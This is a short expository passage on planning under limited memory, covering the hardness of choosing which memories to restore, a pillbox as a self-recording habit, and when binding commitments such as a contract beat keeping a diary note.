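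Choosing well is harder when one cannot write everything down. Berker and colleagues prove that choosing which memories to restore, with a limit on how much can be restored, is NP-hard even for a single agent that can readily find the best plan for any given set of memories. One difficulty is that some memories are valuable only together, like the two halves of a safe's combination.

For people who tend to put off writing notes, the best record is one that the act itself creates. A patient who keeps her pills in a box with a compartment for each day can see whether she has taken today's pill, because taking it empties the compartment. She only has to fill the box once a week.

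Binding is best when a person expects to reject her plan for bad reasons, or when someone else needs to rely on her. It is a poor choice if she is likely to learn something that would justify a change. In January, Ruth should have signed a contract with Adams if she thought Brown might persuade her to change her mind, unless she saw a serious risk that Adams would prove unreliable. If she expected only to forget her reason, she would have done better to add it to the diary entry.
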